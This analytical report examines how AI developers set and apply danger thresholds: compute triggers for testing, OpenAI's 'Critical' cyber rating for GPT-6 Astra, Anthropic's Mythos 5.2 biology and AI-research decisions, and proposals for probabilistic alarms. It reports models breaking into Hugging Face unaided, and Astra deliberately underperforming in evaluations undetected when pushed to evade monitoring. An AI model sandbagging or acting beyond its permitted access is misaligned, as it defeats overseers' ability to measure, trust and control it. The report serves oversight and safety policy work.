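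Anthropic also kept a sixfold buffer. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of danger. Because Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, a model could grow fourfold between tests and still be a factor of 1.5 short. But a developer can only set such a buffer if it can predict what a model with six times the effective compute would do, and it can't extrapolate from scores that are all zero. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It dropped the sixfold figure that October.

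In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer gave a further reason to distrust compute as a trigger for testing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. A rule based on raw computing power ignores algorithmic progress, so it can trigger tests far too late. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If a new test were required each time raw computing power quadrupled, the next test would come after 15 months, when effective compute had grown 16-fold. If algorithms instead supplied a factor of six and computing power only 1.5, the next test would come after 41 months, when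 effective compute had grown 1,800-fold.

A rule based on effective compute avoids this in principle, because effective compute includes improvements in algorithms. At ninefold growth a year, it would require a test about every seven and a half months in both cases. Developers can estimate effective compute from pretraining loss, but this misses much of the recent progress, which came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reproduces some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5, so a rule based only on loss would not have required a retest for o1.

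Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training set-up or evaluation format, and that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

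A time limit works better than a loss threshold here, because it triggers a test after six months of reinforcement learning regardless of the loss. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it kept a time limit for improvements made after pretraining but lengthened it from three months to six. That limit could be too long if AI accelerates research. At ninefold growth a year, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months, but if the rate of progress doubles, it lasts about five, which is less than the six months allowed between tests.

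The same problem affects laws that use compute to decide which models to cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. Many of the Claude models that Kaplan describes would fall outside the Californian definition, although a developer with one larger model still has to publish a framework. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss such models too. Vladimir Nesov replies that Kaplan's claim covers most of the year's models, so the largest may well have used more compute.

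### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated "Critical"

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra is the most fully documented alarm so far.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as "High" for hacking |
| July | OpenAI discloses that models in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | News reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra |
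| 18 August | OpenAI describes preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical |
| 28 August | A large training run resumes after a pause |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

Besides novel end-to-end attacks, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI based its rating mostly on evidence of this ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these with far fewer tokens, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by human experts, it also found new flaws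 in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

One browser and one operating system do not clearly count as "many" systems, and OpenAI's announcement does not include success rates for the expert-led tests. OpenAI raised the alarm without waiting for evidence that fully met its own definition. Because a late alarm is much worse than a false one, that was the right way to read an ambiguous threshold.

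The pause began with the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that OpenAI was pausing work and slowing the model down because of the possible Critical rating. So a test result contributed to the delay, but the intrusion came first. According to Constantin's report on the rewritten framework, the overhead of the new monitoring is about 20% of computing power, which would have been wasted if the alarm had been false.

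The alarm came in time for release but too late for training. The first public warning came 27 days before release, so Astra reached outsiders with safeguards designed for a Critical model. But OpenAI's framework also requires stronger safeguards during the training of a Critical model, and training had already produced the capability by the time tests revealed it. If Astra was the first model past the danger level, the alarm gave no warning before onset.

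Onset may also have been earlier. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, so other models had already broken into a real company without anyone guiding them. We can't tell from one break-in how often those models could repeat it, or whether the target was hardened in the framework's sense. But if the danger level is a success rate of 1% or so, an earlier model had quite possibly reached it, and the Critical rating was late.

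The "High" level gave more warning than any event in August. It came more than six months before the Critical rating and had already led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards with each release. No higher level can give a similar warning about Astra's successors, because Critical is the top of the scale. Their low scores would also be harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

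It is less clear who would make the next such decision. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why Claude Mythos 5.2 did not set off the biology alarm

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, explains both. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

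Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding but harmless research problems. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
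- Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report, from this or any earlier exercise, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still misjudged how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never said what higher number would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually work around the models' characteristic failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

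The doubt is well founded, because the results look like the bottleneck task, where a model does nine steps well and almost always fails the tenth. The time saved nearly doubled between the two models, but the feasibility scores stayed low. If scientific judgement is the hard step, then saving more time on the other steps is weak evidence of how near the model is to CB-2, and better judgement alone could take it there at once. Anthropic could test this by having a specialist supply only the judgements that the model gets wrong. If feasibility then rose from 3 to 8, judgement would be the only skill the model still needed to reach the threshold.

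Time saved also measures only indirectly whether the model can substitute for a specialist, which is the capability CB-2 describes. A more direct test would compare teams that have the model but no specialist with teams that have a specialist but no model. The best-rated report came from a team of phage experts, which may mean that human expertise still mattered, though one report is weak evidence.

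Mowshowitz also rejects the decision that the same model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which requires AI progress to run at double its earlier rate. A few days before, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate doesn't show whether the threshold was crossed, because the policy compares the overall pace of progress with earlier periods. Since July it has stated that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the argument.

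### What outside assessors found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems.

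Two of its findings matter most when earlier models scored zero. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can tell whether a 9.5% upper bound is reassuring. Most policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and left it unclear who had the final say. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite, and they measure written commitments rather than conduct. OpenAI, for example, handled Astra more cautiously than its framework guaranteed.

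*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that industry thresholds for hacking mostly lack a basis in particular threats and rely too heavily on capability tests. Several policies also refer to "meaningful" or "sufficient" uplift but don't specify what an attacker could do without the model. Amazon's policy compares uplift with publicly available research and tools, and the start-up Magic quantifies it as a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

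One proposal is to replace single test scores with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links uncertain quantities, such as whether a model has a skill, how it performs in tests and whether attackers use it. Each link carries a probability, and new evidence about one quantity updates the estimates of the others.

For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can complete an intrusion in 5% of runs, and otherwise assumes that it can't do so at all. Thirty failed runs lower that chance to 2.3%. The model then succeeds in a run where a person supplied the hardest step. If such a success is four times as likely for a model with the capability as for one without, the chance rises to 8.7%. If a late alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, raising an alarm is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 4.8%, as it now does. Under a policy that considered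 only unaided runs, the developer would not have raised an alarm.

A network can also include evidence from outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. No model finished The Last Ones until the following April. People directed the campaign, so it doesn't prove that a model could have run one alone, but it was a strong sign that the zero scores on that range understated the danger.

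The approach is weak in that somebody has to supply the probabilities. The paper's worked example is phishing, which is common enough to provide data. For a capability that no model has shown, most of the numbers would be expert guesses, and two tests that share the same poor scaffold would count as independent evidence unless the network included the scaffold. Writing the guesses down still helps because critics can then dispute a particular guess, such as the factor of four, instead of the whole conclusion.

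### The case for judgement

Developers have reasons for avoiding fixed numbers. When Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, it argued that preset tests can miss new risks or set off an alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI, for example, suspected contamination in ExploitBench and had to write a replacement within weeks, which a policy tied to the original score would not have covered. Anthropic also found that testing every three months led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It also holds that the science of evaluation can't yet support a precise buffer.

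A further argument, made in Anthropic's current policy, is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This bears on how to respond to an alarm, but it is no reason to be vague about whether one has gone off.

The scientific arguments are sound, but they apply more to the choice of tests than to the decision rule. A developer can replace its tests every month and still commit in advance to act once the probability of danger passes a stated level. Developers already use a rough rule like this in some cases. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it could not rule out the Critical level. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had decided the model was below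 that threshold.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when every score is zero, but testing can never rule a capability out completely, so the standard needs a probability to mean anything. Anthropic could have stated, for instance, that it put the chance of Mythos 5.2 being past CB-2 at 4% and would have acted at 10%. Experts could have disagreed with either figure, and after a dozen such decisions outsiders could have checked how accurate the estimates were.
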